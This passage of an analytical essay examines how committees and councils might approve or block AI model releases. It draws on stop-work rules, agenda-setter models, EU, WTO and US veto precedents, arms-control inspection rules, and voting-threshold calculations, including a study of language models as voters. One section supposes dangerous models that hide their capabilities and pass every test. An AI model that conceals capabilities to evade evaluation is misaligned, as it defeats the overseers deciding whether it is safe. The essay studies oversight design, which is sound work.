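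The ban on reprisals matters as much as the right to halt a model, because a junior engineer is unlikely to halt a profitable one if she would lose her job for it. Sahoo and colleagues want similar protection for people who use a veto, including indemnity against legal liability if they act in good faith.

Regulators can also have a right to stop work. Under another rule in the eCFR, the bureau can suspend activities on certain offshore leases if they pose an imminent threat of serious or irreparable harm, or if a court decision makes the suspension necessary. As with stop-work authority, the power depends on stated grounds, so an official cannot use it just because she dislikes a project.

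Stop-work authority may be harder to use in AI development than on an oil rig. A worker who smells gas can usually point to a leak, and an inspector can check that it has been repaired. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding dangerous abilities may have no proof, and it may be impossible to show that the danger has passed. Whoever decides when work restarts then has most of the power. If that is the chief executive of the company selling the model, they could end every stop within an hour. A right to stop also comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, so only a veto before the release can help.

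## The case for committee decisions that stand unless a supermajority objects

Stop-work authority lets one person act immediately and leaves others to correct any mistake. The third view applies the same idea to ordinary decisions. A small committee decides by simple majority, and its decision takes effect and stands unless a supermajority of the larger body objects. The example body works this way and requires 17 of 25 votes to object. Anthropic's original plan for letting shareholders overrule its trust was similar. At Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, a bare majority can send a case to a new panel.

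### Correcting only clear mistakes

A five-member committee can read a model's test reports, question its engineers and meet the same afternoon if attackers begin to misuse it, but a 25-member council cannot do this for every model and every update. If a bare majority of the council could reopen any decision, all 25 members would have to study every case, and the committee would have less reason to work hard on decisions that might not last. Developers and their customers also need to know whether a decision will hold. Requiring a supermajority to object lets the council save its attention for mistakes that are obvious even to people who have not studied the case.

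A calculation shows how a threshold can separate plain mistakes from subtle ones. Suppose each committee member is right 70 percent of the time, and votes on an objection as she voted in the committee. Each of the other 20 council members recognises a plain mistake 90 percent of the time, but is right only 60 percent of the time in a subtle case. If everyone judges independently, the results are:

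| Votes needed to overturn | Plain mistakes overturned | Subtle mistakes overturned | Correct decisions overturned in subtle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | nearly 100% | 72% | 8% |
| 17 | 98% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 20 | 62% | 0.3% | almost none |

With a threshold of 17 votes, the council corrects nearly every plain mistake and almost never overturns a correct decision, which is what the threshold's supporters want. With a threshold of 20, it misses more than a third of the plain mistakes, so a threshold can easily be too high even for this purpose.

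However, the council also lets most subtle mistakes stand when it needs 17 votes to object. If every case were subtle, the committee alone would be right 84 percent of the time. The council's right to object would raise this to 85 percent at a threshold of 17 and to 89 percent at a threshold of 13. Supporters of the 17-vote threshold therefore can't rely on accuracy alone and have to show that frequent reversals do other harm, by slowing decisions or making the committee careless.

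### The committee as agenda setter

The calculation assumes the committee judges honestly but sometimes makes mistakes. But a committee may want something different from the council. The council's right to object then works more like a negotiation in which only the committee can make an offer.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this situation for local budgets. A school superintendent who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, which residents can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level already set by law. The superintendent, whom Romer and Rosenthal call an agenda setter, therefore proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters prefer to the fallback, even if the middle voter would prefer a smaller one.

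The committee in the example body is in a stronger position than Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who needs the support of half the voters. The committee needs only enough members to block an objection, which is nine when the objection threshold is 17.

Suppose up to 10,000 customers can already use a model, and the committee can change this limit. If the council overturns a change, the limit returns to 10,000. The most cautious council member would like a limit of 1,000, the next 2,000, and so on up to 25,000 for the most permissive. Each member objects only if the old limit is closer to her preferred limit than the new one is.

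The member who wants 17,000 will tolerate an increase to 24,000, because that is as far above her figure as the old limit is below it. The eight members who want more than she does will tolerate it too. These nine are enough to block an objection, so a limit of 24,000 stands. At 25,000, she would object too, giving the objectors the 17 votes they need.

The same reasoning gives the limits that survive under other thresholds. The last two columns show what the committee would choose if its members were the five most permissive people on the council, whose middle member wants 23,000, or the five most cautious, whose middle member wants 3,000:

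| Votes needed to overturn | Limits that survive | Choice of a permissive committee | Choice of a cautious committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| 17 | 8,000 to 24,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 to 30,000 | 23,000 | 3,000 |

The council's opinions are the same in every row, and its middle member wants 13,000. When overturning a decision takes 13 votes, neither committee can end up more than 3,000 away from her figure. When it takes 17, the permissive committee gets exactly what it wants, and when it takes 20, both committees do.

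The fallback matters as much as the threshold. If the model is new and overturning an approval means nobody can use it, the middle member will accept any limit up to 26,000 rather than have no release. The permissive committee then gets its limit of 23,000 even if overturning the approval takes only 13 votes. Romer and Rosenthal also found that the setter can extract more when the fallback is worse. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, although the best size for the new one may not depend on the old one. They also warned that zero-base budgeting, under which an agency's budget would drop to nothing without new approval, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain.

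An AI council that can choose only between a broad release and no release may therefore accept a broader release than most of its members want. The council would do better if a successful objection returned the model to a limited release, or if members could propose a different limit. But letting members amend proposals can make it harder to reach a decision. Romer and Rosenthal point out that an agenda setter always produces a decision, whereas a majority choosing freely among several proposals and a fallback may find that every option loses to some other option. They add that leaving the agenda to one body seems to reduce the effort of deciding, which is also the main attraction of a committee.

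Their model covers a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter make a series of proposals, each against whatever the voters last accepted. Over a wide range of problems, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback, even though the voters look ahead. This does not happen in the customer example with a threshold of 13, because once the limit is 16,000, 16 members would object to any further increase. But a real release involves many questions at once, such as who gets access, which safeguards apply and what the model may do by itself. A committee that keeps proposing new combinations of these may gain more than the table suggests.

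These models assume a great deal. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter knows what every voter wants and everyone votes. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A real committee would have to guess how the council would vote, so a sensible one would leave some margin for error. Council members know the existing limit well but may understand little about the new one or about what the committee wants. Lupia (1992) considered how credible endorsements could help voters in this position. An external auditor's opinion could help an AI council in the same way. So could the committee's own vote, since a three-to-two decision gives the other members more reason to look closely than a unanimous one.

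### Approvals and revocations under the same threshold

In the customer example, a higher threshold gave both the permissive committee and the cautious one more freedom. An objection right protects whatever the committee has decided. Sixteen council members cannot stop a release that the committee has approved or bring back a useful model whose approval it has revoked. Whether a high objection threshold is cautious or permissive therefore depends on who sits on the committee.

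This makes the choice of committee members the most important vote the council takes. If the council fills the five seats one at a time by simple majority, a bloc of 13 can take all of them. The other 12 members could not overturn a committee decision on their own, even if an objection needed only 13 votes. The higher threshold matters when some of the bloc change their minds, because overturning a decision takes one defector at 13 votes but five at 17. Drawing committee members by lot, or giving each group on the council seats in proportion to its size, would make it harder for one bloc to hold every seat.

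The rule itself could favour caution by setting two thresholds, for example 13 votes to overturn an approval and 20 to overturn a revocation. The gap would reflect the greater harm a wrong release can do. If overturning an increase in the customer limit also took 13 votes and overturning a cut took 20, the committee could raise the limit from 10,000 to at most 16,000 but could cut it to 2,000. The permissive committee would get 16,000 and the cautious one 3,000.

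This strong protection for severe restrictions works for one decision, but it can lead to a very broad release at the next. Suppose the cautious committee cuts the limit to 3,000 and a permissive committee then takes over. The fallback is now 3,000, and the middle member of the council, who wants 13,000, would accept any limit up to 23,000 over staying at 3,000. The new committee can raise the limit to 23,000, although before the cut it could have set it no higher than 16,000. The council can reduce these swings by capping how far a single decision may move the limit.

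With two thresholds, the rules must also define what counts as an approval. Suppose the limit is 10,000, the developer asks for 20,000, and the committee grants 15,000. The committee could call this a restriction, because the developer got less than it wanted, and claim the protection of the 20-vote threshold. The rules should therefore compare each decision with what the developer is already allowed to do. They should also specify whether refusing to renew a temporary approval counts as a revocation, because otherwise the committee could choose the threshold by choosing the form of its decision.

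Neither threshold helps if the committee does nothing. If it ignores reports of misuse, for example, the council has no decision to overturn. The right to object therefore needs a second rule that lets a number of council members, perhaps five, require the committee to vote on a revocation by a set date. If the committee votes against revocation, the council can object to that decision.

With these additions, setting different objection thresholds for different decisions is a reasonable way to build caution into the system. It is better than using one high threshold for everything, which leaves the degree of caution to whoever wins the committee seats.

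### How often larger bodies object

Several institutions let a decision stand unless a large majority opposes it. Under reverse consensus, every member must oppose the decision to block it. Under reverse qualified majority, blocking it takes the same qualified majority that the body normally requires for approval. This changes who benefits from a high threshold. In a council of 25, nine members can block a penalty if imposing it takes 17 votes, but they can ensure it goes ahead if rejecting it takes 17.

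Under the World Trade Organization's reverse consensus rule, a panel report stands unless all members agree to reject it. Before 1995, the losing government could block a report by itself. Members have never rejected a report since then, because the winner would have to vote against a ruling in its favor. However, losing governments have been able to stall reports by appealing them since the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019.

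The European Union adopted reverse qualified majority voting in 2011 for certain fines on euro-area governments with excessive deficits. Ministers had been reluctant to punish one another, and in 2003 France and Germany had escaped the next step towards sanctions because too few governments would vote for it. Under the new rule, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. The first serious test came in 2016, when the governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission could easily have imposed a penalty under the rule, but it recommended fines of zero, and the governments let this stand.

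Parliament and the Council of the EU have objected to only a handful of the many hundreds of delegated acts, the kind of measure that Article 97 of the AI Act allows. In 2016 Parliament voted 602 to four to reject rules on the information that sellers of investment products must give to customers, and the Commission revised them. In 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a Commission list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. These look like the clear errors for which supporters of the system want to reserve objections. In 2022 an attempt to stop the Commission from labelling some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable failed in Parliament, winning 278 of the 353 votes it needed.

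In the United States, Congress can block a large arms sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which takes a simple majority in each house. If the president vetoes the resolution, the threshold rises to two thirds of each house. The president normally supports a sale that his own administration has proposed, so Congress almost always needs two thirds to block one. It has never blocked a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both houses disapproved a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia by large majorities and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of two thirds.

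Congress could once block arms sales without facing a presidential veto by using a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president does not sign. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 when it held that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Whether concurrent resolutions can bind the president is still disputed in the case of war powers. DeChalus, Ferris and Kim (2026) reported in *House votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke* that the House voted 215 to 208 in June 2026 for a concurrent resolution to limit the president's powers in the conflict with Iran. The Senate's website describes concurrent resolutions as lacking the force of law, but a Democratic aide said this one's backers believed it would be binding. An AI council needs to settle beforehand whether its objections bind the committee, because a dispute over this would probably arise at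 the worst moment.

Federal agency rules provide the richest record. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a rule by joint resolution, again subject to the president's veto. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* reports that agencies have issued more than 109,000 rules since then, and that members of Congress had introduced more than 500 disapproval resolutions by March 2025. By December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every previous year combined* (2025), 42 resolutions had become law, or about one for every 2,600 rules.

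These objections have succeeded only when the president agreed with Congress, which the average does not show. President Trump signed 38 of the 42 that succeeded, including 22 in 2025. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* also lists 17 resolutions that passed both houses but failed because a president vetoed them.

Presidents seldom want to overturn their own agencies' rules, so the Act works mainly after a change of government. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that if Congress adjourns before the 60-day review period has run out, the full period starts again in the next session. A new Congress and a new president can then cancel rules that the old administration issued in its last months. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, calculated that this exposed every rule from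 16 August 2024 onwards to review by the Congress that took office in 2025. Because the Act mostly lets a new majority reverse the previous one, it is a poor example of a wider body correcting clear mistakes. An AI council with staggered terms and no presidential veto would probably use its power differently.

The Act bars an agency from reissuing an overturned rule in "substantially similar" form, as the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center notes, and this ban is worth copying. Without it, a committee could approve nearly the same release the day after its approval was overturned, and the council would have to find 17 votes again. But the ban could also let a single objection keep a model off the market long after its developer had fixed the problem, so it should end once the developer presents new evidence of safety.

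The Act's limits have also led to disputes about what Congress may overturn. It covers rules but not other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases. The American Action Forum's tracker for the Congress of 2025 includes resolutions against a decision on an Alaskan petroleum reserve from April 2022, long before August 2024. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to open California's clean-air waivers to disapproval by Congress (Goldberg, 2026, *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*). The scope of an objection right with a short deadline depends on how the rules define what it covers and when the deadline starts to run.

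| Decision | What it takes to overturn it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panel report | Every member, including the winner | Never |
| EU deficit fine | A qualified majority of governments within ten days | No real test; the Commission recommended zero fines in 2016 |
| EU delegated act | 361 of 720 in Parliament, or 20 of 27 governments | A handful of times |
| US arms sale | A majority of both houses, or two thirds after a veto | Never; one vote short in 1986 |
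| US agency rule | A majority of both houses, or two thirds after a veto | 42 times by December 2025, never over a veto |

### Two rules for starting an inspection

Two arms-control treaties take opposite approaches to deciding whether to send inspectors to a country that another state accuses of cheating. Governments may face the same decision under AI agreements if they ever want to check whether a rival is training forbidden models in a data centre.

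The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any other. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours. The council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

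The council has 41 members, and 31 must vote against an inspection to stop it. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, but they still count towards the total of 41. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection proceeds by voting for it, abstaining or staying away.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 starts from the opposite default. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* explains that at least 30 members of a 51-member council must vote for an inspection, within 96 hours of the request. Otherwise preparations stop. The two rules compare as follows:

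| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes that settle the matter | 31 of 41 against | 30 of 51 in favour |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Members who can prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |

If a request split each council evenly, the chemical inspectors would leave for the airport and the nuclear inspectors would stay at home.

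Negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued for months about how its council should decide on inspections. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, the United States preferred a "red light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the council voted to stop it. It feared that political delays would let evidence of an explosion disappear. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, among others, were more worried that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on military sites. They wanted a "green light" process, in which two thirds or three quarters of the council would have to approve an inspection first.

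An Australian draft would have made the default depend on the evidence. If an inspection request relied on the treaty's own monitoring network, it would go ahead unless two thirds of the council objected. If it relied only on a government's own intelligence, two thirds would have to approve it. This was a good idea because other countries can check shared data more easily than a rival's intelligence. An AI agreement could let shared monitoring trigger an inspection automatically, while a government relying on its own intelligence would have to persuade the council.

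The final number came from bargaining. The chairman of the talks proposed approval by simple majority, which would have been 26 votes. Britain, France, Russia and China were ready to accept three fifths, or 31, but the United States refused to go that high. China insisted it could not sign without a stricter rule than simple majority, and the two sides settled on 30.

Once inspectors are at work, the test-ban treaty lets some decisions stand unless enough council members object. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the body responsible for the treaty, the team must report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. If the team later recommends ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of all members object. These thresholds favour the country under inspection, because 26 members can stop inspectors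 who want to continue, but it takes 34 to keep the inspection going when the inspectors want to leave. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection beyond 60 days need 26 votes in favour.

This mixture suits the different stages. The first visit has to be quick because some evidence fades, while drilling is slow, expensive and intrusive. The main weakness is that starting an inspection requires 30 votes, just when speed matters most. In an AI inspection, a developer could delete records within hours, so the chemical rule would suit the first visit and the nuclear rules would suit the later stages.

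Neither rule has been tested in a real case, because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force and no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) asks why the United States did not demand one in 2018, when it launched missiles at Syrian sites instead. The three-quarters objection threshold could hardly have been the obstacle, since only nine other members would have had to let the inspection proceed. A government may hold back for other reasons, such as fear of revealing its intelligence or prompting a demand in return, so a rule that makes inspections hard to block does not ensure that anyone will request one.

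### Dead letter or anticipated objection

Objections may be rare for three reasons. The council may usually agree with the committee. The right to object may be so hard to use that the committee can ignore it. Or the committee may take that right so seriously that it never makes a decision the council would overturn. This happens in Romer and Rosenthal's model, where voters never reject a proposal because the proposer knows what they will accept and offers nothing worse.

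The number of objections cannot distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence can, such as how committees respond when the threshold changes. If the council lowered its threshold from 17 votes to 13 and the permissive committee in the customer example cut its limit from 23,000 to 16,000, the threshold would clearly matter. But if a committee did not react, that would not show the threshold was irrelevant, because its decision may already have been able to survive the lower threshold. The permissive committee, for example, would keep its limit at 23,000 if the threshold fell from 20 votes to 17.

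Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of this kind for school budgets in Oregon. State law let each district spend an amount that depended largely on its 1916 spending without asking the voters. This fallback varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs. If superintendents were exploiting it, districts with a low fallback should have larger budgets than similar districts with a high one. If voters got what they wanted, the fallback should make no difference. Researchers could study AI committees in the same way if several had different thresholds or fallbacks, or if one committee's council changed members while the models under review stayed much the same.

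Drafts are more direct evidence of whether an objection right works. In 1986, Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from an arms sale to Saudi Arabia before the Senate fell one vote short of overriding his veto. Congress did not block the sale, but its threat to do so changed what Saudi Arabia received. A count of successful objections would miss that change. If an AI committee's files show that it narrowed a release after consulting council members, the objection right is working even if nobody has used it.

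The number of opponents also helps explain why the council does not object. A committee that goes as far as it can without triggering an objection leaves its opponents just short of the threshold. For example, when the cautious committee cuts the customer limit to 8,000 under a threshold of 17, exactly 16 council members would rather have kept the old limit. If private polls repeatedly found 14 to 16 opponents, the committee would probably be counting votes before it decides. If they found 20 and the council still did not object, something other than a lack of votes would be stopping it.

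Whoever controls the calendar may be able to block an objection by delaying the vote. DeChalus and colleagues reported that the House was due to vote on the Iran resolution on 21 May 2026, but Republican leaders cancelled the vote when absences left them about to lose it. The resolution still passed two weeks later. Under a rule that gave members only ten days to object, the same delay could have defeated it. If the committee's allies can decide when the council meets, they can make the right to object useless without changing the threshold, so a fixed number of members should be able to force a vote before the deadline.

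By this evidence, the institutions in the record differ more than their low counts suggest. The WTO's rule is ineffective by design, because its purpose was to make panel reports final. The arms-sale rule has influenced at least one sale that it did not stop. The EU's right to object to delegated acts is hard to use but clearly still works, since the Commission has misjudged the opposition a few times and lost. A committee that tries to anticipate objections without knowing exactly how people will vote would be expected to lose occasionally. An AI council could easily collect the same evidence by keeping the committee's drafts and polling its members in secret after each decision.

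## How the best threshold depends on the cost of mistakes and on shared errors

A committee that approves AI models can make the mistake of releasing a dangerous one or of blocking a safe one. Supporters of a simple majority and supporters of stricter thresholds disagree partly about how much worse the first mistake is. Anyone who has figures for how much worse it is and how often members judge correctly can calculate which threshold does the least harm.

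### The cost ratio

The calculation comes from the economics of organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compared hierarchies, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible, but they were considering ordinary economic projects, where a bad choice mostly wastes money. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees, which can set any threshold in between.

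In this model a proposal is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Each member approves a good proposal with probability p_G and a bad one with the lower probability p_B. The best threshold then depends on a single number, κ (kappa), which is the odds that a proposal is bad before anyone votes, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a bad proposal than to block a good one. If one model in ten is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 9. If releasing a dangerous model is 90 times as bad as blocking a safe one, κ is 10. The best rule minimises

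share of good proposals blocked + κ × share of bad proposals approved.

Suppose that each of the committee's five members approves 80 percent of good models and 25 percent of bad ones, and that they judge independently:

| Votes needed | Good models approved | Bad models approved | Best when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% | below 0.016 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.016 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.19 to 2.33 |
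| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 2.33 to 28 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | above 28 |

The last column follows from the fact that raising the threshold from three votes to four changes the result only for models that get exactly three votes. Good models get exactly three votes 20.5 percent of the time and bad ones 8.8 percent, a ratio of 2.33. If κ is below 2.33, approving these models does more good than harm, so the committee should require a fourth vote only if κ is higher.

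In general, the ratio for a model with k votes out of n is (p_G/p_B)^k × ((1 − p_G)/(1 − p_B))^(n−k). The best threshold is the smallest number of votes at which this ratio reaches κ, or all n votes if no smaller number is enough.

It may be easier to count models. Of 1,000 applications, let 100 be for dangerous models. Moving from three votes to four blocks another 184 safe models and stops about nine dangerous ones, so the fourth vote is worth having if a dangerous release is more than 21 times as bad as a blocked safe model. The fifth vote blocks another 369 safe models and stops one or two dangerous ones. The break-even points depend heavily on how common dangerous models are:

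| Dangerous models among those submitted | Four votes beat three if a dangerous release is worse by a factor of | Five votes beat four if it is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 1 in 10 | 21 | 252 |
| 1 in 100 | 231 | 2,768 |

Founders need only a rough estimate of κ. With these members, turning one no into a yes makes the evidence for a model 12 times stronger, so each break-even point is 12 times the one before. Someone who puts κ at 4 and someone who puts it at 20 should therefore both choose four votes. But if κ is above about 336, even five yes votes are too little evidence, and the committee should refuse every model until it has a better way of judging them.

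A threshold that suits the committee may be far too strict for the council. If all 25 council members were as reliable as the five committee members and voted directly on a release, the best threshold for a κ of 10 would be 15 votes, or 60 percent, compared with 80 percent on the committee. Requiring 17 votes would make sense only if κ were above 824. When members judge independently, the strength of the evidence depends on how many more members vote yes than no, which is nine in a 17-to-8 vote but only three in a four-to-one vote.

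On the same assumptions, a council that needed 15 votes would block only about 0.6 percent of good models and approve almost no bad ones. No real body is likely to do that well. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* also takes into account the cost of evaluating projects, which is one reason to keep a committee small. A more basic problem is that 25 people who read the same test report do not provide 25 independent pieces of evidence.

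### When members make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem fails for the same reason if members' errors are not independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added shared errors to the screening model. They give each member a score made up of two random parts:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

The W part of the score is the same for every member, and might represent a misleading test result that they have all read. Each member also has her own ε, which could reflect her experience or how carefully she read the report. She approves a model if her score falls below a cut-off, which Li and Hai set so that she still approves the right share of good and bad models on average. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how much of the score is shared. When ρ is zero, the members judge independently, and as it approches one, they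 almost always vote the same way.

With a ρ of 0.5, the committee of five gets these results:

| Votes needed | Good models approved, independent | Good models approved, ρ = 0.5 | Bad models approved, independent | Bad models approved, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.2% | 85.3% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 72.9% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 51.2% | 0.1% | 3.8% |

Each member is as reliable as before, but unanimity now lets through almost 40 times as many bad models. It is still the strictest rule, but it protects the public far less than multiplying five separate probabilities would suggest.

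Shared errors also change which threshold is best. Three votes are now best only if κ is between 0.54 and 1.28, four if it is between 1.28 and 3.3, and five if it is higher. Each additional yes vote is weaker evidence, so the committee needs more of them to reach the same level of confidence. If κ is above about 14, even a unanimous vote is not enough to justify a release. A committee with a κ of 20 that assumed its members' errors were independent would require four votes, when no number of votes should be enough for it to approve a model.

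Adding members does not solve this. If each member wrongly blocks 20 percent of good models and ρ is 0.5, a majority of five blocks 14.7 percent, and the majority of an infinitely large committee would still block 11.7 percent. Li and Hai give the formula for this lower limit as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is one member's chance of being right and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five members already achieve most of the possible improvement, so money for a larger committee might be better spent on a second, independent set of tests.

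Shared errors also strengthen the case for a supermajority in a large council. In a very large body with a ρ of 0.5, the best threshold for approving a model is two thirds of the votes when κ is about 2 and about 88 percent when κ is 10. If the members judged independently, a threshold slightly above half would be enough in either case. So whether requiring 17 votes out of 25 is sensible or extreme depends largely on how often the members are wrong together.

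### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

The calculation so far uses the same ρ for good and bad models. But members may be more likely to err together on bad ones, for example if a few dangerous models are good at hiding what they can do. Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote can then be weaker evidence of quality than a divided one.

An extreme example shows how. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten behaves perfectly in every test and fools all five members. Each member approves one in six of the other dangerous models, independently, so she still approves 25 percent of dangerous models overall. She approves 80 percent of safe models, also independently. Out of 1,000 safe and 1,000 dangerous models, the committee would see:

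| Vote | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 328 | 100 |
| 4 to 1 | 410 | 3 |

A model approved by four votes to one is almost certainly safe, while nearly a quarter of those approved unanimously are dangerous. A single vote against approval is reassuring because it shows that the model is not one of the dangerous ones that all five members mistake for safe.

Corruption can have the same effect. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a court's unanimous verdict looks the same whether its judges are honest or captured. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges wanted to convict. An AI committee should not copy this rule, because a developer that had won over all five members could ask one to vote no. The committee would do better to treat a unanimous vote on a high-risk model as a reason to check whether all members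 relied on the same test, and to order another test if they did.

### A test with 28 language models

Li and Hai measured shared errors by asking 28 language models to approve or reject items whose correct answers were known. The models had four tasks:

- checking 400 claims against evidence
- checking 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error
- reviewing 357 short programs, 157 of which had a planted bug
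- judging 400 answers to questions, some true and some common misconceptions.

Twenty of the models had published weights, and the other eight were commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

The models often failed on the same items. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, the average ρ was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question repeatedly, its answers were nearly identical, and taking a majority of three hardly helped. A company that polls several copies of one model therefore gains little over polling one copy.

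Increasing the committee from three models to 25 cut the average loss by 10 to 21 percent on three of the tasks. It slightly raised the loss in mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance.

Li and Hai then used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and correlations, chose a threshold for each committee, and tested it on the other half. They did this for five values of κ between 0.25 and 4. The loss is the sum given earlier, multiplied by 100:

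| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority every time | 60.25 |
| Best threshold for κ, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best threshold for κ, allowing for shared errors | 50.77 |

Accounting for both the cost of mistakes and shared errors cut the loss by about 16 percent, and more than four fifths of that reduction came from the cost of mistakes. The further gain from modelling shared errors was small on average, at 1.73 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33), although modelling them changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases.

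These results support the strict view's main claim against a fixed simple majority, that the threshold should be higher when a wrong approval would do more harm. They also count against a fixed supermajority, because the best threshold fell when wrong approvals did little harm. But the highest κ in the test was 4, and a committee that fears a catastrophe might set it far higher. The example above suggests that shared errors could matter much more at those values than they did on these benchmarks.

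The voters were AI models giving one-word answers to questions with known answers. The findings apply directly to a company that uses a panel of models to screen code or advise its safety committee. They apply to human members only by analogy, since people can call witnesses and argue with each other, and their errors may be more or less correlated than those of models. The correlation between models also depended on how they answered. When Li and Hai let 11 open-weight models reason before answering, the estimated correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, though the drop in mathematics could have been chance. They found no clear fall among the commercial models, but had few pairs to compare.

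When human experts tend to get the same cases wrong, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos point out that expert groups face mostly easy tasks and a few surprisingly difficult ones, such as predicting an election upset, on which most members are wrong. Suppose that each member is right 80 percent of the time on 70 percent of cases, and only 40 percent of the time on the rest. A majority vote of five members is then right in 75.5 percent of all cases, and a majority vote of 25 in 74.6 percent. The larger group does better on the easy cases but is wrong more often on the hard ones, where its help would be most valuable.

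### When members vote against their own evidence

The screening model assumes that members vote the same way whatever the threshold. Members who think about the effect of their vote may vote differently under a strict rule, which could undo the rule's benefit.

The best-known version of this argument concerns juries. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which is in effect a claim about the cost of mistakes. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that anyone who accepts this maxim will naturally want to require more votes to convict. But in *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a model in which requiring unanimity can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

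Their reasoning also applies to a five-member committee that must be unanimous to approve an AI model. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally common, both mistakes are equally bad, and each member has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Supporters of simple majority point out that, under unanimity, a member with doubts may defer to her four colleagues, because her vote matters only if they all vote to approve. But if every member voted yes regardless of her own evidence, a yes vote would reveal nothing, and she would have no reason to defer to the others. In equilibrium, members who see signs of danger vote to approve 58 percent of the time.

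| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, members follow their evidence | 16% | 84% |
| 5 of 5, members follow their evidence | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5 of 5, members vote strategically | 18% | 51% |

Unanimity with strategic voting does worse than simple majority on both counts. In this example, simple majority gives members no such reason to vote against their evidence.

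The result depends on how members weigh the two mistakes. If they think releasing a dangerous model is four times as bad as blocking a safe one, strategic members approve 1.5 percent of dangerous models under unanimity and 10 percent under simple majority. Unanimity then protects the public better, but it also blocks 75 percent of safe models, compared with 36 percent under simple majority. Simple majority still has the lower total loss, 0.76 compared with 0.81. Strategic voting therefore weakens the case for unanimity, but it does not always make unanimity less safe than simple majority.

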